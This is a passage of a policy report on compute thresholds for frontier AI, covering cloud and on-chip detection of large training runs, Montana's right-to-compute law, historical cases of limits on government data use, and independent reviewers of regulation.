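A regulator can find the largest customers with much less information. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours, without looking at the customer's data or code, and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of the legal threshold. If 10^26 operations take 69 million chip-hours, as estimated earlier, a customer who rented 100 chips for a month would use about 0.1% of that amount, and the provider would have nothing to report.

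A threshold in chip-hours would miss customers who split a training run among several providers. Chip-hours also include work other than training, so a company could pass the threshold just by running a popular chatbot.

Software can help tell the difference by looking for patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In tests on ten types of model, it identified AI training with 95% accuracy. That can still produce many false alarms if few customers are training models. Suppose a provider has 10,000 large jobs, of which 100 are AI training, and the software is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds:

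correct alarms: 95% of 100 = 95

false alarms: 5% of 9,900 = 495

About 84% of the alarms would be false. The provider could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only customers who have already used a very large number of chip-hours. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works against customers who disguise their training.

### Reports and chip checks that reveal less

Regulators could also collect or publish totals instead of individual records. A cloud company might report how many customers fall into each size band and name only those above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires a yearly report to Congress with anonymous, combined figures on incidents.

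Publishing only totals does little to hide each company's data when few companies contribute. If two developers contribute to a published figure, each can subtract its own number and learn the other's. If only five companies are regulated, news reports may also make it easy to identify which one had an "anonymous" incident. A statistics office would normally withhold a figure based on so few companies. Congress could require the same here, though the public would learn less.

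The most private design would tell a regulator only whether a cluster had exceeded the legal threshold, yes or no. Tamper-resistant hardware could count the cluster's operations, compare the total with the threshold and return a signed answer without revealing the total, the data or the model. Sastry and colleagues hoped for roughly this when they suggested a single bit of information.

However, a series of such answers can reveal much more. If the regulator may choose a new threshold each time, each question can halve the range in which the total lies, so ten questions can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The law would therefore have to fix the question and how often the regulator may ask it. It should also let a developer contest a wrong answer, probably by showing an inspector the underlying records.

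Counting operations on each chip isn't enough to identify a frontier training run. In a 10^26 run on 32,000 chips, each chip performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in three months. A chip that answers users' questions at the same speed for a year performs about four times as many. The hardware would have to detect which chips worked together and whether they were training a model, and therefore observe far more than it reported.

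Ansari compares several ways to build such counters. Nvidia's H100 already has some, but they were designed for debugging and are the easiest to tamper with. One proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, using up to 0.5% of the H100's transistors. Another would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. Researchers estimate that developing on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years, and that installing enough of the new chips would take another four years.

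Until then, regulators have to rely mainly on companies' own figures. The EU, for example, has no independent technical means of verifying the compute totals that developers report. On-chip checks could fix that, but they risk scope creep. The monitoring hardware would be in every chip, including those sold to buyers whom no compute rule covers, and a later government could change what the hardware reports.

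### Right-to-compute laws

Some legislators want a general limit on every computing restriction. Montana was the first state to enact one, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), and its governor signed the law in April 2025. The preamble to the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) states that federal and state governments were increasingly proposing "far-reaching restrictions" on private computing.

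The main clause of Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) covers government actions that restrict people's ability to own or use computing resources for lawful purposes and infringe their fundamental rights to property and free expression. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to serve a compelling government interest. The standard resembles strict scrutiny, the hardest test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. The government must show that its aim is important enough and that a lighter restriction would not achieve it.

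A court would first have to decide whether a compute rule restricts anyone's use of a computer. A duty to publish a safety plan probably doesn't, because the developer can keep training its model, but a state ban on owning more than 16 AI chips without a licence clearly would. The state could argue that preventing a biological attack is a compelling interest, but it would have to explain why such a low limit was necessary. The test is therefore hardest to meet for rules that would reach universities, small firms and hobbyists.

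Montana's law doesn't reject AI safety rules altogether. The bill's title, as listed in Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), also refers to shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

A state law can't override a valid federal one, so Montana's protection would not block the FRONTIER Act or the superintelligence ban. Montana's legislature could also pass a later statute that conflicts with it, so the clause mainly restrains state agencies and local governments. In 2025, legislators in Ohio proposed a similar statute, while some in New Hampshire proposed putting the right in the state constitution, where an ordinary law could not override it.

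## Whether legal limits on government data have held

A limit on what government records can be used for fails if officials ignore it, reinterpret it or persuade the legislature to lift it, and all three have happened. Two of the more durable limits cover US gun buyers' records and German truck drivers' toll data. The FBI destroys its records of approved gun buyers within a day, and German law bars every authority except the toll collector from accessing the toll data.

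| Data | Promise and legal form | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census answers | Statistics only; in law for individuals since 1929 | Second World War | Congress suspended the limit from 1942 to 1947 |
| US Social Security number | One programme only; custom, not law | Agencies wanted a common number | It became a general identifier |
| Singapore's contact-tracing data | Contact tracing only; a minister's statement | A murder investigation | Police gained access, which Parliament then narrowed |
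| EU asylum fingerprints | Deciding which country handles a claim; EU regulation | Terrorism, then migration | Legislators widened the uses in 2013 and 2024 |
| US tax records | Confidential, with listed exceptions; statute of 1976 | Immigration enforcement | The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses; courts blocked further sharing |
| US gun purchases | No registry, and deletion within 24 hours; statutes | Terrorism and gun crime | Largely held, though dealers' old records are in dispute |
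| German truck-toll data | Tolls only; statute that overrides other laws | Murder and shooting investigations | Held against repeated calls for police access |

### Promises with no law behind them

To encourage Americans to answer the 1910 census, President William Howard Taft proclaimed that nobody could "be harmed in any way by furnishing the information required". A 1909 law protected businesses' answers but not individuals'. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data* (Anderson and Seltzer, 2009) describes how little protection the proclamation gave. During the First World War, officials argued that it had no legal force and used census answers to prosecute men who had not registered for the draft. In 1922 the census director admitted to regularly giving the tax authorities children's ages, which helped them enforce a tax on businesses that employed child labour.

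Congress extended the legal protection to individuals in 1929. When the Women's Bureau of the Labor Department asked for the names, addresses and occupations of women in Rochester, New York, the Census Bureau refused, and in 1930 the Attorney General agreed that the law allowed it to refuse.

The Social Security number spread to new uses without anyone breaking a rule. The government created it in 1936 to record workers' earnings for a single programme. In 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system of account numbers for people. Few did until computers made a shared number convenient. The civil service adopted it in 1961, and the tax authorities and the armed forces followed later that decade.

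From 1946 to 1972, Social Security cards carried the words "not for identification". Many people thought this limited how the number could be used, but the agency meant only that the card did not prove its holder's identity. Congress restricted new uses of the number in 1974 but exempted many existing ones, and two years later it let states use the number for taxes, welfare and driving licences.

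In 2020 Singapore's government asked residents to use TraceTogether, an app or small device that recorded who had been near whom. That June, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the technology, said the data were purely for contact tracing. But the police already had a general power to demand data for criminal investigations, and no law exempted TraceTogether. In January 2021, when nearly 80% of residents had joined, another minister told Parliament that this power covered TraceTogether data. The police had already used the power in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the criminal code when he made the promise.

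Parliament passed a law the next month that let police access the data only for seven categories of serious crime and set prison terms for misuse. The law allowed less access than the police's general power did, but more than the original promise.

Australia had avoided the problem by passing a law for its own app in May 2020. The law made other uses of the data a crime, with up to five years in prison, and overrode any law that would have allowed them. It deserves slightly less credit than the comparison suggests, because the app found very few contacts and investigators had little reason to want its data.

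### Legislatures that lifted their own limits

The census law of 1929 bound officials, but Congress could change it. In 1939 the FBI proposed giving intelligence agencies access to individual census answers. The census director, William Lane Austin, organised opposition to this, and the administration forced him to retire in early 1941. His successor, J.C. Capt, revived the proposal within days of his confirmation. The Senate passed Capt's version that August, but a suspicious House committee held it up.

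After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt suggested adding the proposal to the Second War Powers bill, which Congress passed in March 1942. The head of any federal agency could then ask in writing for any Commerce Department record, including census answers, "for use in connection with the conduct of the war".

The Census Bureau gave officials block-by-block figures showing where Japanese Americans lived, as the government was sending them to internment camps. For decades the bureau denied having handed over names, but Anderson, a historian, and Seltzer, a statistician, found memos in the files of the Commerce Department's chief clerk showing that it had. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II*, on August 4, 1943, the Treasury Secretary requested the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, on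 behalf of the Secret Service. The bureau supplied them seven days later.

The official reason was a threat that a man had made against President Roosevelt 17 months earlier, on his way to an internment camp. He had since been in hospital with schizophrenia. Seltzer took the quick reply as a sign that such requests were routine, though the two researchers found no record of a similar request for other parts of the country.

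Agencies also wanted data on businesses. Anderson and Seltzer documented nine episodes of disclosure between 1942 and 1945 and found that three agencies made at least 31 requests in the first 96 days. Kincannon, who directed the Census Bureau from 2002 to 2008, also cites lists from December 1942 that include data on individual people and firms.

Roosevelt's rules for the programme required agencies to send a copy of each statistical request to an oversight office in the Bureau of the Budget, whose head had to remind them to do so. Anderson and Seltzer found only one of the Commerce Department's required reports to the office in the department's archives. The rule also left out requests without a statistical purpose, such as the one for the Secret Service, so it did not cover the worst disclosures.

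Congress let the wartime clause lapse in March 1947, and the rules of 1929 applied again. The expiry date worked, but it could not undo what agencies had already done with the data, and it did not make that history public. Okamura, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*, told a federal commission on the internment that since 1960 the bureau had been advertising its confidentiality with a story that it refused to give the War Department names in 1942.

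The European Union expanded the permitted uses of its asylum fingerprint database, Eurodac, in peacetime. Since 2003, national authorities have used it to check whether an asylum seeker has already applied in another member state or entered through one, which helps determine which country must handle the claim. The first regulation allowed no other use. In 2013, legislators let police forces and Europol, the EU police agency, search the fingerprints for terrorism and serious crime investigations if a search of other databases had failed. The EU's data-protection supervisor objected that already having the data did not justify using them for another purpose.

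A further regulation in 2024 turned Eurodac into a general migration database. It lowered the minimum age from 14 to six, added facial images and identity details, and made it easier to use the records for deportations. Supporters gave reasons for each change, such as that fingerprints can help identify a missing child. The purpose limit forced a public debate and a vote each time, as a sunset clause does for surveillance powers, but most of the people in the database could not vote.

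### Tax records and immigration enforcement

Until 1976 the US executive branch largely controlled access to tax returns. After the Watergate scandal exposed White House efforts to harass people on an "enemies list", Congress made tax records confidential except in cases listed in the law. One exception, in section 6103 of the tax code, lets agencies obtain limited information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. A request must include the taxpayer's name and address, the law under which the agency is investigating and why the information may be relevant. Only employees "personally and directly engaged" in the case may receive it.

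In April 2025 the IRS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed an agreement to use this exception to locate people who had stayed in the country after a final order to leave. ICE's attempts to get the data had begun two months earlier, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) recounts:

- In February ICE asked for addresses, Social Security numbers, relatives and other details for about 700,000 people. The IRS found that the request did not meet the legal requirements and refused.
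- In June it asked for data on more than 7 million people, and an ICE official wrote that the main goal was "to enrich" the agency's data. The IRS refused again.
- Later that month it asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. Treasury officials told IRS staff to bypass the lawyer who had overseen the second refusal and seek approval from someone else, who gave it the same day.

On August 7, 2025, the IRS gave ICE 47,289 addresses, about 3.7% of the number requested. ICE had named one employee as personally and directly engaged in every investigation. If that employee had spent one minute on each of the 1.28 million investigations, it would have taken about ten years of full-time work.

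The government won the first appeal in February 2026, when Judge Edwards (2026) held in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* that section 6103 lets the IRS disclose an address alone in response to a valid request. The agency's own manual had called requests for only an address invalid, but the court found the statute clear. The court considered only the two agencies' written agreement, which told the IRS to reject incomplete requests, and gave no opinion on what the agencies had done since.

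In September another panel of the same court reviewed what the agencies had done and upheld a November 2025 order that blocked the IRS from sharing the data with ICE. Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns* quotes the court's finding that the IRS checked only whether ICE had typed five or nine digits, of any kind, in the address field. The IRS had already admitted that some of the addresses ICE supplied were incomplete, and a few entries read "Unknown Address", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026). The IRS estimated that this affected fewer than 5% of its disclosures, which could still mean more than 2,000 people.

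The government complained that the order hindered criminal investigations. Judge Cornelia Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said it disagreed and would keep using every lawful tool.

A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they already have. The government appealed, and at a hearing on October 7, judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the law could let it target almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. There was no sign of a decision by early December.

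Section 6103 has therefore worked slowly. Its detailed conditions gave judges definite rules to enforce, but the first order came more than three months after the data had left the IRS. The February ruling also still lets ICE request addresses for real criminal cases if it meets the conditions for each person. If that remains the law, section 6103 will prevent bulk transfers but will not keep tax records out of immigration enforcement entirely.

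### Gun checks and deleted records

Since 1998, licensed gun dealers in the United States have used an FBI system to check whether a buyer may legally own a gun. Many gun owners feared that the checks would produce a national list of gun owners and their guns. The Brady Act of 1993, which created the system, forbids the government from using it to create a registry. A 1986 law also bars regulations that would centralise dealers' records.

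At first the FBI kept records of approved gun purchases for up to six months so that it could audit the background check system. The National Rifle Association sued, but in 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that temporary storage did not amount to a registry. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI wanted to search the records for people it had detained. The Justice Department refused because it believed the law did not allow such searches.

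Congress then shortened the storage period, and since 2004 the FBI has had to destroy identifying information about approved buyers within 24 hours. Two years earlier, GAO had warned that next-day deletion would make it harder to recover guns from sales the FBI had wrongly approved. In a six-month period, the FBI had used stored records to begin recovering guns in 235 such cases, and it could not have done so in 228 of them under next-day deletion.

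Some records survive, because the dealer keeps a form for each sale. When police find a gun at a crime scene, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) can trace it through the manufacturer to the dealer, who looks up the buyer. But dealers who go out of business must send their forms to ATF, which held about 920 million such records in 2021, most of them as digital images.

Gun-rights groups see this archive as the beginnings of a registry. ATF answers that its staff cannot search the images by a buyer's name. In 2016 GAO found that the archive complied with the law, but that ATF had broken the ban on centralising records by keeping other data from dealers that had closed on one of its own servers. ATF deleted those data. The archive remains a weak point because software that reads text in images could probably make it searchable, and only the law and ATF's own practice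 prevent that.

### Germany's truck-toll data

Germany has charged trucks for using its motorways since 2005. Satellite units in the trucks and cameras above the road record their journeys, and these records would interest the police. In 2003, before charging began, a local court ordered the toll company to release data that could help trace a stolen truck. Legislators responded by adding a sentence that forbids anyone to transfer, use or seize toll data under any other law. The operator must also immediately delete images of vehicles that owe no toll.

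Interior Minister Wolfgang Schäuble proposed giving the police access to toll data in late 2005, after investigators had been unable to use it in murder cases, but the ban stayed. The ban came under more pressure when a truck driver began firing at other vehicles on the motorways in 2008. He fired more than 700 shots over about five years. Police set up their own number-plate readers along the affected routes, compared the results with the places where bullets had struck, and arrested him in 2013. The head of the federal criminal police then asked for access to toll data in serious cases.

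The police might have arrested him earlier if the law had let them use the toll data. They caught him instead by photographing large numbers of innocent drivers.

### What made some limits last

Deletion offers the best protection because it still works if the law changes. If Congress had repealed the gun-registry ban last year, the FBI could have started a list of new buyers, but it could not have recovered the records it had destroyed since 2004. Slow deletion weakens this protection, though. TraceTogether deleted its data after 25 days, which left the police enough time to ask for it.

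Where officials need to keep data longer, the law should explicitly override other powers. Germany's toll law and Australia's app law did this, while Singapore's police could rely on an older general power. In the US tax case, the government relied on an exception in the confidentiality law itself. Drafters have to examine each exception as carefully as the main rule, and consider what an official could do by using it a million times.

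A later law can repeal any ordinary statute. Germany has some further protection because its Constitutional Court ruled in a 1983 census case that people have a right to control the use of their personal data. A law that opened the toll records to the police would have to meet that standard. American gun owners rely more on politics. About a third of US adults own a gun, and their organisations had the money and motivation to sue over six months of storage. Japanese Americans in 1942 were a small minority, and US law barred most of the immigrants among them from becoming citizens.

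Keeping records outside the government helps because officials must then request them one at a time. Gun dealers hold records this way, as did the private consortium that ran the German toll system until the state took it over in 2018. But companies can still be forced to hand over what they hold. Anderson and Seltzer describe an antitrust case against the St. Regis Paper Company in which the government sought the company's own copies of its census forms. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that census confidentiality law did not protect those copies, and Congress amended the law the next year to cover them.

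Criminal penalties don't explain which limits held. The 1929 census law had them, but they no longer applied once Congress made disclosure legal. The Brady Act has no special penalty for officials who build a registry, yet its ban has largely held. Penalties probably work better against employees who act alone. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who leaked President Trump's tax records, received five years in prison in 2024. An official who follows orders and has a lawyer's approval has much less to fear, especially while the same administration controls the prosecutors. Court rulings can increase that official's risk, since the law punishes wilful disclosure. FedScoop reports that the judges in one of the tax cases warned that the IRS was now "on notice twice over" about its 2025 disclosures.

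These seven cases cannot show how often purpose limits fail, because they are not a random sample. Broken promises attract more historians, journalists and lawsuits than kept ones, which makes failure look more common than it is. Secrecy makes it look less common. The Census Bureau's disclosure of names stayed hidden for more than 60 years, and other apparent successes may hide something similar. It is also hard to tell which feature mattered most. Gun owners' political strength helped produce the 24-hour rule, and deletion might have been harder to win or keep without that strength.

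A short list of frontier developers under an AI law would be fairly easy to protect, since it would contain little personal information and the companies could afford to challenge misuse. Checks on cloud customers could work like background checks on gun buyers. The government would tell the cloud company whether a customer may proceed and then delete the query within a day, and investigators who needed the company's own record would have to ask for that customer by name. A chip registry would be much riskier, because it would have to track each chip for years and the chips' owners would include universities and small firms with no strong lobby. Sellers could hold most of those records. The law could block requests for them under other laws, as Germany's clause does, and explicitly protect the copies that owners keep. Each chip's records should also have a deletion date, which the FRONTIER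 Act does not set for the reports it collects.

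## Independent reviewers and mandatory evaluations

The Census Bureau's wartime disclosures stayed hidden for decades, partly because nobody outside the executive branch was checking. Legislators can appoint a standing reviewer, either a person or a board, with access to secret information to study how officials use a power. They can also give the job to an audit office, which works for the legislature and can examine almost any agency. Or they can require the regulator to review its own rule on a schedule, which is inexpensive but has usually led to few changes.

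| Reviewer | Who reviews | Clearest result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation | A senior lawyer | Shorter detention at ports, 2014 | Ministers can ignore the advice |
| Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor | A senior lawyer | Narrower secrecy offence, 2016 | Slow or missing responses |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Five part-time or full-time members | Helped end bulk collection of phone records, 2015 | The president can leave it without a quorum |
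| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Officials and industry experts | Microsoft accepted its criticisms, 2024 | No statute behind it |
| US Government Accountability Office | Auditors who work for Congress | ATF deleted unlawfully centralised gun records | Agencies can leave its advice unused |
| Section 610 of the US Regulatory Flexibility Act | The regulator itself | Few changes to rules | Agencies disagree about which rules it covers |

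### Britain's reviewer of terrorism laws

Britain has had outside reviewers of its terrorism laws since the late 1970s, and a 2006 act requires a report every year. The reviewer can read classified files and question officials, but can only recommend changes. The Home Secretary, whose department runs much of the system, appoints the reviewer and must put each report before Parliament.

Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000 let police in designated areas search people without suspecting them of anything. Lord Carlile, the reviewer from 2001 to 2011, repeatedly complained that they overused it. In the year to March 2010 the police made about 101,000 of these searches in Great Britain, and none led to an arrest for terrorism. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the power in January 2010. The Home Secretary suspended it that July, and Parliament replaced it with a narrower one in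 2012. Carlile's reports gave critics good evidence for years, but only the court's ruling forced the change.

His successor, David Anderson, had more direct influence. Partly in response to his reports, Parliament cut the maximum time officers could hold a traveller at a port from nine hours to six. In 2015 Anderson made 124 recommendations on surveillance, including that judges should issue most warrants instead of ministers. Parliament compromised the next year by requiring both a minister and a judge to approve them. But the same act also gave the agencies clearer authority for bulk collection and let the government order internet companies to keep records of the services their customers connected to.

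Reviewers sometimes favour broader powers. Carlile supported a failed plan to let police hold terrorism suspects for 42 days without charge. In 2025 the current reviewer, Jonathan Hall, recommended a new power against organisations that act for hostile states, similar to the power to ban terrorist groups. An independent reviewer of a compute rule might also conclude that the rule covers too little.

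### Australia's monitor

Australia copied the British post in 2010 and gave its holder, called the monitor, stronger protection. The government can remove the monitor only on limited grounds, such as misbehaviour, and the monitor can compel people to give evidence.

The first monitor, Bret Walker, recommended in 2012 that Parliament repeal control orders, which restrict people who have not been convicted, and the security service's power to detain people for questioning. The government kept both at the time. In his last report, Walker complained that it had not responded even to his proposals for strengthening the law. In 2014 the government introduced a bill to abolish his post as unnecessary bureaucracy, then changed its mind as the Islamic State group gained ground in Iraq and Syria.

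Parliament extended control orders instead of ending them, and later lowered the minimum age for them from 16 to 14. In 2020, eight years after Walker's report, it repealed the detention power, which the security service had never used. The same act let the service question people about more subjects, including espionage, and lowered the minimum age for questioning to 14.

Roger Gyles, the second monitor, had quicker success with a 2014 law that made it a crime to reveal information about certain secret operations. Gyles objected that it could punish journalists for harmless reports. The government accepted his recommendations, and in 2016 Parliament limited the basic offence for outsiders to disclosures that endangered someone or harmed an operation. The change had little effect on the security service, so it was probably easier to accept than the loss of a power would have been.

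### The US privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board began in 2004 as part of the White House. One member, Lanny Davis, resigned in 2007 after officials made more than 200 changes to its first report. Congress then turned the board into a separate agency, but it had no quorum until 2012. Its full-time chairman had been in the job for only days when Edward Snowden's first disclosures appeared in June 2013.

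In January 2014 the board reported on the bulk collection of phone records. Three of its five members concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme and that the government should end it. The board found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the programme in 2015, although Snowden's leak, a court ruling and the approaching expiry date also contributed to that decision.

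The board reported in 2016 that officials had fully or partly carried out all 22 recommendations from its reports on section 215 and section 702, or had taken significant steps towards doing so. In that total, a change in training materials counts the same as the end of a surveillance programme. In 2023 a majority of the board recommended that a court approve most searches for Americans' messages under section 702. Congress rejected a warrant requirement the next year and widened the law.

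A smaller study offers a better model for judging a compute rule. In 2020 the board published figures on the phone-records programme that had replaced bulk collection. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it didn't already have. The NSA had already stopped the programme, but with these figures Congress could finally compare its cost with its results.

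On January 21, 2025, the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign within two days or be fired. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and sued after they were dismissed. The chair also left, so the board had only one member, a Republican. According to The Record, the board then could not open or close projects, though its staff could continue work that members had already approved. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) notes that the board was reviewing facial recognition at airports at the time.

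The law gives members six-year terms, but Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains that it doesn't expressly stop the president from firing them. Judge Reggie Walton inferred from the board's design that members were protected from firing, and he reinstated both men in May. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, an appeals court suspended that ruling on July 1, reasoning that the president can fire senior officials unless a statute clearly says otherwise.

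The court later paused the appeal to wait for a Supreme Court case on the same subject. It had apparently not ruled by November 13, 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged it to side with the board. By then Felten could not return, because the longest he could have served ended in January. A victory could still restore LeBlanc, whose term runs to 2028, but the board needs three members for a quorum.

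### Removal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court decided the other case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026. It ruled 6–3 that Congress could not stop the president from firing Federal Trade Commission members without cause, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had allowed such limits.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority focused on agencies that carry out a law against private parties, which includes writing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. A regulator enforcing a compute rule would do at least some of these things, so Congress probably could not protect its leaders from removal.

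A board that only investigates and advises has a better argument for protection from removal. The privacy board cannot regulate a company or decide a legal claim, and the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power. But the board's members must show both that the Constitution permits this protection and that their statute provides it. Congress could settle the statutory question for a new AI reviewer with one clear sentence about the grounds for removal.

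The Congressional Research Service also suggests that Congress could restrain presidential control by requiring a quorum before an agency acts. A quorum could prevent one party from using a regulator's powers alone, but it can increase presidential control over a watchdog, because a president who wants less scrutiny only has to remove enough members to stop its work. A law could let the remaining members finish and publish reviews but still require a quorum for new recommendations.

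Congress could also put the reviewer in the legislative branch. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes the majority as accepting that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. An office that reports to Congress on whether a law covers the right firms fits that description, provided it doesn't also enforce the law.

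### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection than the privacy board. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create it in 2021, and the department set it up the next year to study major cyberattacks, much as crash investigators study plane accidents. Its members came from government and industry. The board had no power to demand evidence, so it depended on companies to cooperate.

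The board still produced one very effective report. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the board had identified.

In January 2025 the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board had not returned by the summer of 2026. A statute could have preserved the board's legal existence and duties, but the privacy board's experience suggests it would not have guaranteed enough members to do the work.

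Incident investigations like the board's can also help legislators review the scope of the rules, because an investigator who finds the cause of an accident can tell them whether the company was covered and whether compliance would have helped. The FRONTIER Act requires little more in an incident report than a date and a short description, which would rarely be enough to answer either question.

### What audit offices can do

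GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person early. The office has broad legal access to agency records, and agencies must tell Congress in writing within 180 days what they have done about its recommendations. Agencies typically carry out about three-quarters of the recommendations within four years.

That rate is high partly because many recommendations concern paperwork or management. GAO had less influence over the thresholds in export controls and cash reporting, where it exposed problems but could not change the numbers. It was more successful when it found a clear violation, as with ATF's copies of gun dealers' records.

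An audit office such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is harder for a president to silence, but it depends on Congress for money. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by almost half, although the cut did not become law. GAO also has thousands of other programmes to examine, so it may not return to a small AI rule for years unless a statute requires it to.

### When regulators review their own rules

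Since 1980, Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required US federal agencies to review their own rules within ten years if the rules have a significant economic effect on many small organisations. Agencies must consider complaints, overlap with other rules and changes in technology, and decide whether to keep, amend or repeal each rule.

In 1999 GAO reported that agencies disagreed about which rules the review requirement covered. Some considered a rule's effect on small organisations when they adopted it, while others considered its effect when the review fell due. An agency that looks only at the original effect would never have to review a compute rule that covered five giant companies at first and 200 small ones ten years later.

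Ten years is also far too long. At the rate of improvement used earlier, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost less than $1 million by then.

Compulsory reviews have often been a formality. In a 2007 study of nine agencies, GAO counted more than 1,300 reviews of existing rules over six years. Reviews required by law most often led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. In 2014, GAO found that more than 90% of 246 reviews completed under a presidential initiative had led agencies to revise, clarify or remove rules. These findings suggest that officials seldom change a rule just because a review is due. They don't show that voluntary reviews are better at finding bad rules, because agencies could choose to review the rules they already wanted to change.

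Britain set a shorter deadline in 2015. Regulations that affect businesses normally need a clause requiring a review within five years, and the minister has to consider whether a less burdensome rule could achieve the same aims. Ministers can omit the clause if they explain why a review would be inappropriate. The National Audit Office, Britain's equivalent of GAO, complained in 2016 that departments were paying too little attention to the actual effects of their regulatory decisions. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of the reviews, has complained that many arrive late or not at all.

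Neither system penalizes a missed review much, since the regulation stays in force. A compute rule could instead suspend its duties for the smallest covered firms if the regulator misses the deadline. That would give the regulator a reason to finish the review on time without leaving the largest developers unsupervised.

### Article 112 of the EU AI Act

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets review deadlines for the European Commission. Each year the Commission must consider whether to amend the lists of prohibited AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must evaluate whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. The Commission must report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

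Parts of this schedule focus mainly on whether to expand the act. One of the 2028 evaluations must consider extending the categories of high-risk uses or adding new ones, but it isn't required to consider removing any. The 2029 report comes closer to measuring scope, because it must cover how many companies have entered the market since the act began to apply, and how many of them are small or medium-sized. But it won't show how many small firms the compute threshold covers, what they pay to comply, or how many stayed out of the market because of the rules.

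The timing is also poor for a compute rule. By August 2029, a training run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP could cost less than $4 million, down from $14 million. The Commission can change the threshold sooner, but Article 112 doesn't require it to publish an evaluation of the threshold first.

The Commission would also judge its own work with limited staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit evaluating frontier models had 36 people when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. A team that small might have to choose between examining the newest models and studying the effects of its rules. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's institutions, would be a natural outside reviewer, but Article 112 gives it no role.

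### The FRONTIER Act's audit-office report

Section 7 of the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report to two congressional committees every year. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the report would cover the market for licensed verification organisations, their independence from the AI industry and ways to preserve that independence. The summary doesn't mention the auditors that other large developers would have to hire, or any GAO review of whether the law covers the right companies.

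Independence matters because a verifier with only about five possible customers may hesitate to criticise one of them. But even a fully independent verifier would have no reason to tell Congress that the law had applied to a university or missed a start-up's dangerous model. Only the Under Secretary would have a regular duty to consider who the law covers, as part of the threshold reviews every two years.

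Congress could add that subject to GAO's report at little cost. The Under Secretary should have to publish a reply before the next threshold review, so that GAO's evidence can affect the decision. The bill should also state that GAO may read confidential incident reports despite the need-to-know rule.

### What a review of scope should measure

A reviewer first needs to count the covered developers and record why each is covered. A firm might have done a large training run itself, modified someone else's model or been bought by a large company. If most newly covered firms are included because of how the rules count compute, legislators need to fix the counting rules, and raising the threshold may not help.

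The FRONTIER Act's registry would not show how many small firms the law had reached, because it leaves out the lowest tier. A firm in that tier that keeps its model private might not be recorded anywhere. Counting these firms would require a one-page confidential notice from every covered developer, which would be a small extra duty.

The reviewer should then compare compliance costs with revenue. Compliance spending of $2 million a year is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 10% for one earning $20 million. An average across all covered firms would hide this difference. The figures should also include suppliers that do extra work for a covered customer, and firms that cancelled a training run to stay exempt. Interviews could help find firms that cancelled runs, though firms have an incentive to exaggerate what a rule cost them.

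Two ratios would show how well the rule is aimed:

share of covered firms that pose a serious risk = covered firms with a dangerous model ÷ all covered firms

share of incidents the rule reaches = serious incidents involving covered models ÷ all serious incidents

Suppose a reviewer collects these invented figures:

| | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
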